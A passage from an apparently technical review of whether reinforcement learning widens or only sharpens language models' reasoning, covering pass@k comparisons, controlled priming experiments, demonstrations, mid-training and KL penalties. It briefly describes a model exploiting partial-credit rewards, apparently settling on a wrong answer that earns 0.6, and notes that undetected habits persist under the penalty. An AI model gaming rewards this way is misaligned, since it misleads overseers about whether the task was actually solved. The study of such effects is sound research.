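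The 256-token limit weakens the comparison somewhat, because the base model might have solved the hardest problems by its usual method with more tokens. Even so, training produced a more efficient method that the base model hardly ever used. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that simplified logic circuits. They tested it on 40 circuits at each of four difficulty levels. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts, although it had rarely solved any of these in 1,024 attempts before training.

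Help from another model can bring larger gains. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that plain RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points across five models. Choosing training problems by difficulty and adding a teacher model's solutions to about 20 problems in each of three rounds raised it by 9.8 points over the base models. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, instead let a stronger model influence the choice of token mainly where the model in training is uncertain.

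### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Supporters of RLVR also object that pass@k gives base models credit for lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues checked this by reading the models' reasoning on the hardest problems each had solved. On a set of school math problems, the base model had at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained one. Luck is also hard to credit for their coding results, because a guess rarely passes a full set of tests.

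*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong with greedy decoding before training and right afterward. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, and its average success rate on a single sample was 23.5 percent. Because the base model's correct answers were fairly common on average, these problems provide little evidence about rare behaviors.

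The objection has more force on difficult problems. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) gave models 192 attempts at each of 50 hard problems and had another model judge both the reasoning and the answer. In one version of this check, the base model solved 5 problems without its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and 25 with it. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 26 without thinking and 30 with it. Testing the models only without thinking would therefore have greatly exaggerated what training added, because the base model could already solve nearly as many problems with thinking turned on.

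### Does an exploration bonus go beyond sharpening?

On three mathematics benchmarks, ordinary GRPO did worse than the starting model at large k. Tuyls and colleagues added a novelty bonus to GRPO, which removed this deficit.

Responses from the model trained with the bonus also looked much less typical of the starting model. In that respect, the method went beyond sharpening in the formal sense, which favors responses to which the base model assigns high probability. But an unusual response can still solve a problem that the starting model could already solve in another way. Counting the problems gained and lost, as The Invisible Leash does, would show whether the bonus made new problems solvable.

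### Where the dispute stands

As of October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* still described the question as debated. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a problem as newly solved only if the base model can't solve it with any number of attempts, which no amount of sampling can confirm. Several of the main comparisons also used nucleus sampling, which drops unlikely tokens, so a few "unsolvable" problems may be solvable with different settings.

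At realistic numbers of attempts, the evidence favors a moderate version of the sharpening view, in which most of the benefit of ordinary RLVR comes from making the base model's occasional successes reliable. At large k, the trained model usually solves fewer problems than the base model, although the net loss is often only a few percent. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary RLVR can only "exploit, preserve, or collapse" what the base model contains. That claim is too strong if it refers to complete solutions, because Abdulsalam and colleagues' models learned to build solutions they had almost never produced before.

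In 2026, AI systems solved several long-open mathematical problems. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs by computer, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The systems can't have recalled published proofs of these results, because none existed, but a base model may still give a small positive probability to a proof that nobody has written. If a model finds a proof once in 100,000 attempts, it has a 95 percent chance of finding it in 300,000 attempts, even if training never raised the probability of success on each attempt. To determine how much of the achievement came from training and how much from search, researchers would have to estimate how often the model succeeded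 before reinforcement learning, with the same tools and guidance.

### From checkable answers to human preferences

Preference training shares some of these problems. It also learns from the current model's own responses, and improving responses to one prompt can worsen responses to another. But it differs from RLVR in three ways that make it risky to apply the RLVR results to it directly.

One difference between RLHF and reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards is the feedback. When every response in a group is wrong, GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward learns nothing from that group, but a person can still say which of two bad responses is better. A model trained on preferences can therefore reach a good response through a series of small improvements, even if it never samples that response at first. This works only if each intermediate step is better than the last and the judge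 can tell.

The goal of RLHF also differs from that of RLVR, because a checker treats all correct answers as equal, while people may prefer one good response to another. Suppose the reference model gives an excellent response with reward 1 half the time, a good one with reward 0.8 a tenth of the time, and responses with reward 0 the rest of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy cuts the good response from 10 to 2.6 percent. Losing correct solutions is a failure of training in RLVR, but this reduction is optimal under the RLHF objective. It still matters if some users would have preferred the response with reward 0.8.

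The third difference is the strength of the penalty. Preference training often uses a β of 0.05 or 0.1, while the RLVR experiments mostly used a very small penalty or none. Yue and colleagues found that a penalty of 0.001 barely changed pass@1 but made pass@128 much lower, and Yang's weak penalty didn't prevent the crossover either. A much stronger penalty should keep the model closer to the reference model's range of responses, but it would also make rare responses harder to adopt. These experiments don't show which effect would matter more.

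Evidence from preference-tuned models mostly concerns the variety of their outputs. Chen, Zheng and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which RLHF made outputs less diverse, which fits the earlier finding that DPO often left only one distinct answer to a question. But a model can lose variety and still be able to produce good responses, so these studies don't settle whether it can still produce what its reference model could. A direct test would sample both models many times on the same prompts and judge every response. Sampling 256 responses per prompt from each model on 500 prompts would require 256,000 judgments, and even a small error rate among the judges could hide the rare responses the test is meant to find. It would take less work to train on human preferences with different values of β and measure the results on tasks with checkable answers.

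## Experiments that set the starting probability in advance

Outsiders rarely know what data a model was pretrained on, so benchmark comparisons leave it uncertain what the base model had already learned. Several groups have therefore trained the starting model themselves, choosing which responses, skills or methods it learns before reinforcement learning begins.

### Changing the probability of one quotation

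An experiment from August 2026 used a line from a film as a very simple target. The researchers took four Qwen models and fine-tuned two copies of each, one to make the quotation more likely and one to make it less likely. They then trained all three versions of each model with a sparse reward, which was at least 0.5 for a response containing the quotation and 0 for any other. The table shows how often the unaltered and primed models gave the quotation in 10,000 samples.

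| Model | Unaltered, before | Unaltered, after | Primed, before | Primed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.8% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 8.0% | 92.5% |

Each row compares copies of the same model, so differences in size or architecture can't explain why priming helped. The copies trained to avoid the quotation never gave it, before or after reinforcement learning. The largest model never gave it without priming either, though its true probability of doing so may not have been zero.

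The unaltered 7-billion-parameter model made little progress for about 40 steps and then learned quickly. The researchers say the 1.7-billion-parameter model failed, although its rate rose twentyfold.

### Is the threshold in the model or the sampling budget?

These results suggest a threshold between 0.5 and 3.5 percent. But the number of successes depends on how many responses the model samples as well as on its starting probability. The table shows the expected number of successes in the first 40 steps if the probability doesn't change.

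| Starting probability | 8 responses per step | 64 responses per step |
|---|---|---|
| 3.52% | 11 | 90 |
| 0.48% | 1.5 | 12 |
| 0.31% | 1 | 8 |

The model that starts at 0.48 percent would see about as many successes with 64 responses per step as the 3.52 percent model would with 8. It could also keep 8 responses per step and train for about 290 steps. The measured threshold therefore depends on the sampling budget as well as the model. To find out how much the budget explains, researchers would have to train the same model with several different numbers of responses per step.

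The number of successes can't explain every result. The same researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one competition problem, counting the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The unaltered model started at 3.9 percent, slightly above the starting rate of the model that learned the quotation almost perfectly, but reached only 10.2 percent. A primed copy went from 26.6 to 85.9 percent.

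The researchers attribute the stall to the model rarely sampling a complete correct solution. But with 8 responses per step, a model that succeeds 3.9 percent of the time would produce at least one correct solution in about 27 percent of steps. Perhaps the model learned less from each success, because a derivation can vary in many more ways than a fixed quotation. The evidence is also thin, since each of these percentages comes from 128 samples. The unaltered model improved from 5 correct answers to 13.

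### Rewards for partial success

Changing the reward had a much larger effect. In a second version of the mathematics task, a 32-billion-parameter model checked each response for five steps of the solution, such as factoring the equation and counting the solutions of one factor. Later steps earned more, and completing all five earned 0.6. The correct answer, 117, earned 1. With this reward, the unaltered model reached 92.2 percent, compared with 86.7 percent for the primed copy.

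The base model covered the early steps much better than the full solution, so the new reward gave it successes to build on. The reward also gave the model outside information, because someone who knew the solution had written the checklist. The result shows that training can overcome poor coverage of complete responses, but only with a more informative reward.

Partial credit did not always help. Rewarding similarity in spelling to the quotation raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's final rate from 10 to 49 percent, but the 8-billion-parameter model still never produced the line. On the mathematics problem, the copy trained to avoid the correct solution raised its average reward to about 0.6 without ever answering correctly. The answer 118, which counts the pair (0, 0) twice, earned exactly 0.6, so the model may have settled on it.

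### Removing a method

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which methods a model had learned, rather than the probability of one response. Their problems used arithmetic on 11 numbers relabeled with arbitrary symbols. In some problems, the model had to find the result from a starting number and a list of operations. In others, it had to find the starting number from the result. A model can work forward through the operations or backward from the end, and each method suits one kind of problem.

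Three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model were fine-tuned, one on forward solutions, one on backward solutions and one on a mixture. All three scored about 80 percent on problems with two to five operations, and were then trained with GRPO on problems with six to nine. Accuracy leveled off at about 60 percent for the forward-only model and 50 percent for the backward-only one, but the mixed model reached at least 95 percent on both kinds of problem.

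The mixed model initially chose a method at random. If each method has a 50 percent chance, a group of eight responses includes both more than 99 percent of the time, so GRPO can easily compare them. Always using the better one would add a KL penalty of only 0.035 at the β of 0.05 used here. In the single-method models, reinforcement learning improved their existing method but didn't produce the other one. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new kinds of reasoning emerge in any of their runs, which lasted 500 to 1,000 steps.

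### New responses and new skills

Almost every long response a model samples is a string it has never written before, so new responses are easy to find. A skill is a procedure that works on many prompts. Making one quotation common changes a response but doesn't show that the model has learned a skill, because the experiment tested no other quotations.

Good evidence of a new skill would be success on problems that the base model almost never solved and that training never rewarded. The skill's starting probability doesn't have to be zero, because a model can learn the skill on easier problems and then use it on harder ones, as Abdulsalam and colleagues' string-rewriting model did.

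In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with 25 functions that change strings of letters, for example by removing the vowels or reversing the order. They gave the functions meaningless names and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to apply each one from its name alone. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to problems that applied two functions in succession. The test problems used functions that the model had learned during fine-tuning but hadn't seen during reinforcement learning.

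Accuracy rose from 5 to about 30 percent on problems with three functions and from 1 to 15 percent on problems with four, though training included neither. When reinforcement learning used only single functions, accuracy on these longer problems stayed near zero. On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with roughly 1,000 attempts. This is the opposite of the crossover found on many mathematics benchmarks.

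The experiment was designed so that the starting model covered the individual functions, and training on pairs provided the intermediate successes. The starting model must sometimes have solved pairs, because training discarded every problem on which all 16 attempts failed. It mainly struggled to combine functions. On problems with three functions, it ignored the composition in more than half its responses and misread the structure in more than a third. After training, it no longer ignored the composition, and most remaining errors came from applying a single function incorrectly.

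Even so, the new skill was far from complete. The model trained on pairs solved 64 percent of two-function problems, as it would if it applied each function correctly 80 percent of the time. At that rate, it should have solved 51 percent of three-function problems, but it solved 27 percent.

Training only on successful examples worked much less well. Yuan and colleagues repeatedly sampled solutions to the same two-function problems and fine-tuned the model on the correct ones. The fine-tuned model solved 15 percent of two-function problems and never more than 2.6 percent of three-function ones. Good coverage of the parts was therefore not enough without a suitable training method. This may be because reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of failed responses, many of which ignored the composition in this experiment.

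The skill also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle whose solution is an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. A model that had learned Countdown's basic skills solved 17 percent of three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on string composition, with no further Countdown training, it solved 35 percent. A model with the same string training but no Countdown basics failed completely.

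### Why composition sometimes fails

*OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained separately on pairs of mathematical skills usually couldn't combine them, even though they often scored above 69 percent on each. Yuan and colleagues argue that such training gives a model no incentive to learn to combine skills. Results from their own model trained only on single functions support this explanation. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also supports it, and recommends training on combined tasks because the gains carry over to the individual skills as well.

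Rewarding combined tasks isn't enough if the model almost never solves them. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained directly with reinforcement learning on chains of four string functions stayed below 3 percent accuracy. When supervised training on composed examples came first, it brought accuracy to about 40 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50 percent with half the total token budget. Yuan and colleagues' model reached 15 percent on four-function problems after training on pairs of functions. The two experiments used different functions and training procedures, but both fit the idea that a model needs to solve some simpler combinations before it can learn longer ones.

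The order in which models learn skills also fits this idea. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented each Countdown solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. The model mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and learned to produce tree shapes it hadn't seen in training.

Methods that don't combine known parts are harder to learn. OMEGA reports near-zero accuracy on most problems that require a qualitatively new strategy, even after reinforcement learning. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports the same for writing simulations of unfamiliar kinds of motion, such as perfectly periodic paths, although the models could combine skills they had already learned. Neither study gave the models a series of easier successes leading to the new methods, so these failures don't prove that reinforcement learning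 can never discover them.

### Models pretrained on synthetic problems

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, also controlled pretraining. They trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations. They then applied GRPO to problems of different lengths and counted an answer as correct only if every reasoning step was also right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

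On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored close to zero. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training works best on problems at the "edge of competence".

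That edge depends partly on the sampling budget. If pass@128 on a problem is 50 percent, the model solves it about once in 185 attempts. Six attempts, the number the paper uses when comparing computing budgets, would include a success only 3 percent of the time. But in a batch of 1,024 such problems, the model would still solve about 33 at least once. If it learns steps from those successes that also apply to other problems, it doesn't need a success on every problem.

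A second experiment changed the setting of the word problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Pretraining covered one setting thoroughly but included only two-operation problems in the other. When the second setting made up 0 or 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning didn't transfer the model's skills to it. With 1 percent, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems there, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. This again suggests that a base model needs the parts more than complete solutions. However, if the percentages refer to tokens, 1 percent of the 10 billion used in pretraining is 100 million, so the parts were not rare in absolute terms.

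### When long demonstrations are rare

In *How Reinforcement Learning after Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) studied a case simple enough to analyze mathematically. The task is to multiply d numbers, each +1 or −1, to get their parity. In the training data, a fraction p of the responses are long and give the running product after each number, while the rest are short and give only the final answer. For example, the long response to +1, −1, −1 is +1, −1, +1.

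With 50 numbers, transformers learned the long method during pretraining but could only guess when they gave short answers. They also gave long and short answers in the same proportions as the data. At p = 25 percent, random samples were right 62.5 percent of the time, because all the long answers and half the short ones were correct. Greedy decoding always picked a short answer, so it scored 50 percent.

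Under greedy decoding, the model switches to long answers when p exceeds 1/3. A long response always begins by repeating the first number. A short response is a guess that matches the first number half the time. Once the model has written that number, the odds of continuing to stopping are therefore p to (1 − p)/2. Greedy decoding continues only if p > (1 − p)/2, which means p > 1/3.

Reinforcement learning raises p because long answers are correct twice as often as short ones. If each round trains the model to imitate its correct responses, the odds of a long answer double. One round takes p from 25 to 40 percent, which is enough for greedy decoding to give perfect answers. Reaching perfect greedy answers takes six rounds if p starts at 1 percent and 19 if it starts at one in a million. For a simplified linear model, Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the number of rounds grows only with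 log((1 − p)/p), where p is the starting value.

That count assumes that the model samples some long answers in each round. If the probability of a long answer were one in a million, a round of 3,200 responses, the size they used for one of their algorithms, would include one only 0.3 percent of the time. Their guarantee of efficient learning therefore requires that p not be exponentially small in d.

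The model was already using the new skill in a quarter of its random samples, although under greedy decoding it seems to gain the skill almost at once. It first had to learn the skill during pretraining. When reinforcement learning began too early, responses could grow longer without becoming accurate.

### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) varied how much a model had learned before reinforcement learning began. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and applied GRPO to checkpoints saved along the way. At the checkpoint with only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, GRPO raised pass@1 on GSM8K's school math problems from about 2 to 18 percent and also raised pass@32 substantially.

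A 2 percent success rate is not especially rare at this sampling budget, since drawing 32 responses to each of 512 problems would give about 330 correct responses per step. The actual starting rate may have been lower, because the 2 percent was measured with eight worked examples in the prompt, while the trained models were tested without any. Results at this stage also depended on the random seed. One run improved greatly, while another barely improved at pass@1 and got worse at pass@32. By 10 billion tokens, this difference had disappeared.

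Bansal and colleagues argue that the sharpening seen in other work comes from supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when they applied it directly to a checkpoint, but slightly lowered pass@32 when they fine-tuned the same checkpoint first, although pass@1 still rose. But fine-tuning had already produced a large gain in pass@32, which left less for reinforcement learning to add. Their tests also stopped at 32 attempts, and some crossovers in other models appeared only after about 200.

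They also varied the number of responses per problem, using a fully pretrained model of the same size. On hard problems, which the model had solved at most 8 times in 64 attempts, training with 5 responses per problem reached about the same final accuracy as training with 64. For a problem with a 5 percent success rate, the chance of at least one success is 23 percent with 5 attempts and 96 percent with 64. Using fewer responses misses more successes on each problem, but the same computation covers more problems, so a model can still learn from the successes spread across them.

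On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, direct reinforcement learning helped less. Pretraining a 4-billion-parameter model on the same data raised its starting accuracy but didn't increase the gain from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the 1-billion-parameter model's pretraining substantially increased that model's gain.

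## Using demonstrations to widen coverage before preference training

The extra mathematical text in Bansal and colleagues' experiment changed the model that reinforcement learning started from, while the reinforcement learning procedure stayed the same. Developers can do the same for a particular behavior by collecting demonstrations of it, training the model on them, and using the result as the new reference model.

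### The mixture bound

Suppose a demonstration policy π_demo gives the desired responses, and the new reference model follows it with probability α and the old reference model otherwise:

π_new(y|x) = (1 − α)·π_ref(y|x) + α·π_demo(y|x).

Neither term can be negative, so π_new(y|x) is at least α·π_demo(y|x) for every response, and the density ratio π_demo/π_new is at most 1/α. With a weight of 1 percent, the ratio can't exceed 100, no matter how long the responses are or how rare they were before.

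The table applies this to the one-in-a-million behavior at β = 0.1, with demonstrations that always show it.

| Weight α | Expected draws until the behavior appears | Behavior's probability under π* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.01% | 9,900 | 69% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 96% |
| 1% | 100 | 99.6% |
| 10% | 10 | 99.96% |

Raising a behavior's weight above 1 percent barely changes the optimum, but it makes the behavior easier to sample. In a group of 16 responses, the behavior appears at least once 15 percent of the time at a weight of 1 percent and 81 percent of the time at 10 percent.

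The optimum moves because the penalty now measures distance from a different model. A model that always gives the behavior incurs a penalty of 1.38 relative to the old reference model and 0.46 relative to the new one. It is still just as far from the original model, but the penalty no longer includes most of that distance.

The demonstrations don't have to be optimal, because π*/π_new is at most 1/α times π*/π_demo, where α is the weight on the demonstrations. If one demonstration in 50 shows the behavior, a weight of 1 percent raises its probability to about one in 5,000. The optimal policy produces the behavior 82 percent of the time, so the ratio π*/π_new for it is about 4,100.

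In theory this has almost no downside, since a 1 percent mixture lowers the probability of any other response by at most 1 percent. But when a model is fine-tuned on demonstrations alone, the best fit is π_demo, which corresponds to α = 1 and drops everything the demonstrations leave out. To aim for the 1 percent mixture, a developer would have to train on one demonstration for every 99 of the old model's own responses and rely on likelihood training to cover both. Ordinary fine-tuning usually stops somewhere between the old model and π_demo, and the drawbacks described below depend heavily on where it stops.

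### Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) established the standard RLHF sequence with InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on rankings of responses, and ran reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned models also wrote most of the responses that labelers ranked, so the demonstrations influenced what the labelers saw.

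"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" doesn't isolate the effect of the demonstrations in its main comparisons. People preferred the finished 175-billion-parameter model, which was trained on both demonstrations and preferences, to GPT-3 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples.

DeepSeek trained reasoning models with and without initial demonstrations. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had none, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. It needed little extra coverage on problems of typical difficulty, because a model that solves a problem 15.6 percent of the time has a 93 percent chance of solving it at least once in 16 samples. But its responses were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek first fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning,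 known as cold-start data. The finished model scored 79.8 percent on AIME 2024, according to Nature Asia. It also went through further stages of training, so even the 1.9-point difference may not come from the cold start.

Demonstrations matter much more when the starting model never succeeds. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. Each model could do either operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts per problem. Some copies then received 100 or 300 demonstrations of combined problems before GRPO. The table shows pass@1 before and after GRPO.

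| Model | No demonstrations | 100 demonstrations | 300 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0%, 0% | 6%, 45% | 75%, 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0%, 0% | 5%, 31% | 19%, 87% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0%, 48% | 55%, 98% | 96%, 99% |

Gemma improved without demonstrations because it could already solve a few of the training problems. According to its training logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 problems at least once in 64 attempts.

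Other copies learned only the first operation in isolation and saw the second only in the combined demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations, GRPO still achieved nothing. With 300, the models succeeded in 0.1–0.5 percent of attempts, and GRPO raised this to 17–40 percent. These models still failed almost every test of the second operation on its own, so testing skills separately can miss a skill that a model uses only in combination with others.

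Later systems use cold starts for behaviors that a base model rarely shows. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) trained a model to abandon a confused line of reasoning and start again. It used GPT-4o to insert a few steps of bad reasoning followed by a restart into existing solutions, and then fine-tuned the model on the result. *InftyThink+* (2026) requires responses with a particular structure. Its reinforcement learning collapsed without a cold start, but reward rose steadily when one was used.

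### Adding data late in pretraining

Mid-training is a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning in which developers train a model on large amounts of selected data, often mathematics, code and worked reasoning. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained seven base models on about 27 billion tokens of such data. When they ran reinforcement learning on four of the base models without mid-training, most stayed near zero on AIME. The exception was Nemotron-H, whose pretraining data may have included more mathematics.

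In mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.3 model with mid-training led the version without it by 40 points before reinforcement learning and by about 37 afterward, so its advantage came directly from mid-training. In code, its lead grew from 8.5 points to about 14, which is better evidence that mid-training made reinforcement learning more effective. Science results for two other models also suggest this. Reinforcement learning lowered the scores of the Llama and Mistral base models on a set of graduate-level questions, but raised those of their mid-trained versions by 15 and 18 points.

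The choice of training problems favored the mid-trained models. Runwal and colleagues selected mathematics problems that the mid-trained Granite model solved exactly once in 16 attempts. The base models would have solved these less often and might have learned more from easier ones.

More mid-training doesn't always increase the gain from reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues also varied how many of the harder problems the model saw in pretraining in their experiments with synthetic word problems. Reinforcement learning helped most when those problems made up about a fifth of the data, raising pass@128 on still longer problems by more than 22 points. When the model saw more of them, the final model was better, but reinforcement learning contributed less.

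The extra data can come from the model itself. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) trained a model on its own solutions, written using 16 different strategies. After reinforcement learning, average pass@64 was 48.1 percent, compared with 44.2 percent without mid-training. In agent training, *MidTool* (2026) found that models with and without mid-training reached similar rewards in the training environment, but the mid-trained ones did clearly better on outside tests of tool use. Two starting points can therefore reach similar training rewards without being equally good.

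### Expert hints during training

A developer can also leave the starting model unchanged and supply part of a solution during reinforcement learning. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed 128 times in a row. For each, they looked for the shortest opening of a human-written solution from which the model could succeed at least once. They then trained on equal numbers of problems with and without these openings, rewarding the model only for finishing correctly, not for reproducing the human text.

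The table shows results on the hard training problems without any hints.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Fine-tuning on full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |
| Fine-tuning on hints plus the model's own correct continuations | 5.1% | 24.5% |

The untrained model solved a few of these problems when retested. Hints also helped on new problems, raising pass@1 on HMMT 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, from 31.0 to 37.8 percent. They helped most when the training set also contained 1,000 easy problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning then concentrated on the easy problems, and the model solved the hard ones only 2.2 percent of the time, compared with 14.0 percent with hints.

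Practicing with hints can help a model solve problems without them because it learns to succeed more often from a good opening. Suppose a model writes a useful opening once in 1,000 attempts and succeeds from there 1 percent of the time, so it solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts. If practice raises its success rate from that opening to 50 percent, it solves the problem once in 2,000 attempts, and training can then reward the opening too. This works only if the model can reach such openings by itself. When Qu and colleagues told the model not to restate any of the hint, it did better on problems with hints and worse on problems without them. They conclude that revisiting the hinted steps connects them to reasoning the model could have started alone.

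Hints change what the model samples but not the reference model, so they don't change the optimum under a KL penalty. *POPE* avoided this problem by training without a KL penalty.

In Jiang and colleagues' token-level mixture, a stronger model guides the choice of uncertain tokens. This raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on nine benchmarks to 46.7, compared with 42.8 for ordinary reinforcement learning. Adding complete expert solutions to the training groups gave no improvement, while supplying the first half of each solution as a hint gave 44.1. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the half-solution hints lowered the average from 20.6 to 19.0, probably because the model was too weak to complete the solutions.

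### Loss of variety

Fine-tuning on demonstrations can make a model much less likely to produce responses unlike those demonstrations. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured diversity on 15 tasks and found that fine-tuning on reasoning traces from two teacher models removed 62 percent of the base model's diversity. Further fine-tuning on instruction data from many sources recovered a median of 40 percent of the lost diversity. This suggests that the loss came more from the narrowness of the data than from fine-tuning itself.

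A model unavoidably loses some variety when it stops making mistakes. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) studied board games in which a position can have several optimal moves, and found that fine-tuned models often lost more variety than their accuracy required. Training on several optimal moves for each position preserved some of that variety.

A KL penalty in later training doesn't restore good responses that fine-tuning has made rare, because it pulls toward the fine-tuned model. Suppose fine-tuning cuts the probability of a good response from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.1, the response would need about 0.47 more reward to end up with the same odds as it would have had without that drop. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports this effect in a small Qwen model trained on school mathematics. As fine-tuning continued,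 pass@1 rose while pass@k at large k fell, and reinforcement learning from the later checkpoints didn't restore the lost pass@k.

Preserving variety seems to help, but only modestly. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) changed the fine-tuning loss to encourage variety where several next tokens are plausible. After reinforcement learning, average mathematics scores were higher than with the usual loss, by 2.1 points for one model and 1.2 for another.

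### Learning the form without the skill

A model can copy the appearance of good demonstrations without learning how to produce correct responses. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the model that trained on complete expert solutions picked up the expert's habit of writing "okay" and "wait" but became little more accurate. *VideoZoomer* (2025), which trains a model to zoom in on parts of a video, reports that the model learned the format of the tool calls from demonstrations but relied too heavily on the expert's usual line of reasoning. Its developers added examples in which an expert corrected the model's own failures.

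Training loss doesn't reliably reveal the problem. *HaPRL* (2026) found that checkpoints with a lower loss on demonstrations of image search often got stuck repeating the same steps when acting on their own. The developers instead chose the starting checkpoint for reinforcement learning by watching how each one behaved on 20 new prompts.

### Better scores but a worse starting point

The fine-tuned model with the highest score may not be the best after reinforcement learning, although developers often assume it will be. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested this assumption on hundreds of models and found many exceptions. Repeating the same demonstrations for more epochs kept improving a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score before reinforcement learning but lowered its score afterward. Training on the shortest demonstrations also raised scores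 quickly but left less to gain from reinforcement learning.

When Kang and colleagues compared different sets of demonstrations, pass@64 measured before reinforcement learning predicted the final result much better than pass@1 did. The rank correlation between pass@64 and the final result was 0.94 with a Llama model and 0.98 with a Mistral model, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for pass@1. This is some of the most direct evidence that coverage matters in practice.

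Sometimes the demonstrations do more harm than reinforcement learning can repair. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) reports accuracy on three tests of video understanding.

| Training | VideoMME | MVBench | VideoMMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 67.1 | 54.7 |
| Fine-tuning on written reasoning | 60.1 | 64.0 | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 61.7 | 64.3 | 53.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 66.1 | 71.2 | 56.4 |

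The model trained with both stages scored below the base model on every test. Its developers describe large collections of written reasoning as often noisy, and the base model could already do these tasks fairly well.

There is no agreed rule for how many demonstrations to use. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* concludes from a mathematical model that fine-tuning works best with a few challenging examples, and that adding more can weaken useful structure from pretraining. But in Kang and colleagues' experiments, adding more distinct examples kept improving the Mistral model's final result, while hardly changing the Qwen3 model's result. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) argues that ordinary fine-tuning generalizes well if the prompts are varied and the demonstrations include reasoning.

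### Flaws that become cheap to keep

Using the fine-tuned model as the reference also changes which behaviors the KL penalty preserves. Suppose a bad habit appears in 0.1 percent of the original model's responses but 20 percent of the demonstrations, and the fine-tuned model reproduces it at the 20 percent rate. If the judge deducts 0.2 for the habit, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 still shows it 3.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.014 percent if the original model were the reference. If the judge doesn't detect the habit, it stays at 20 percent, because the KL penalty now keeps the policy close to a model that has it.

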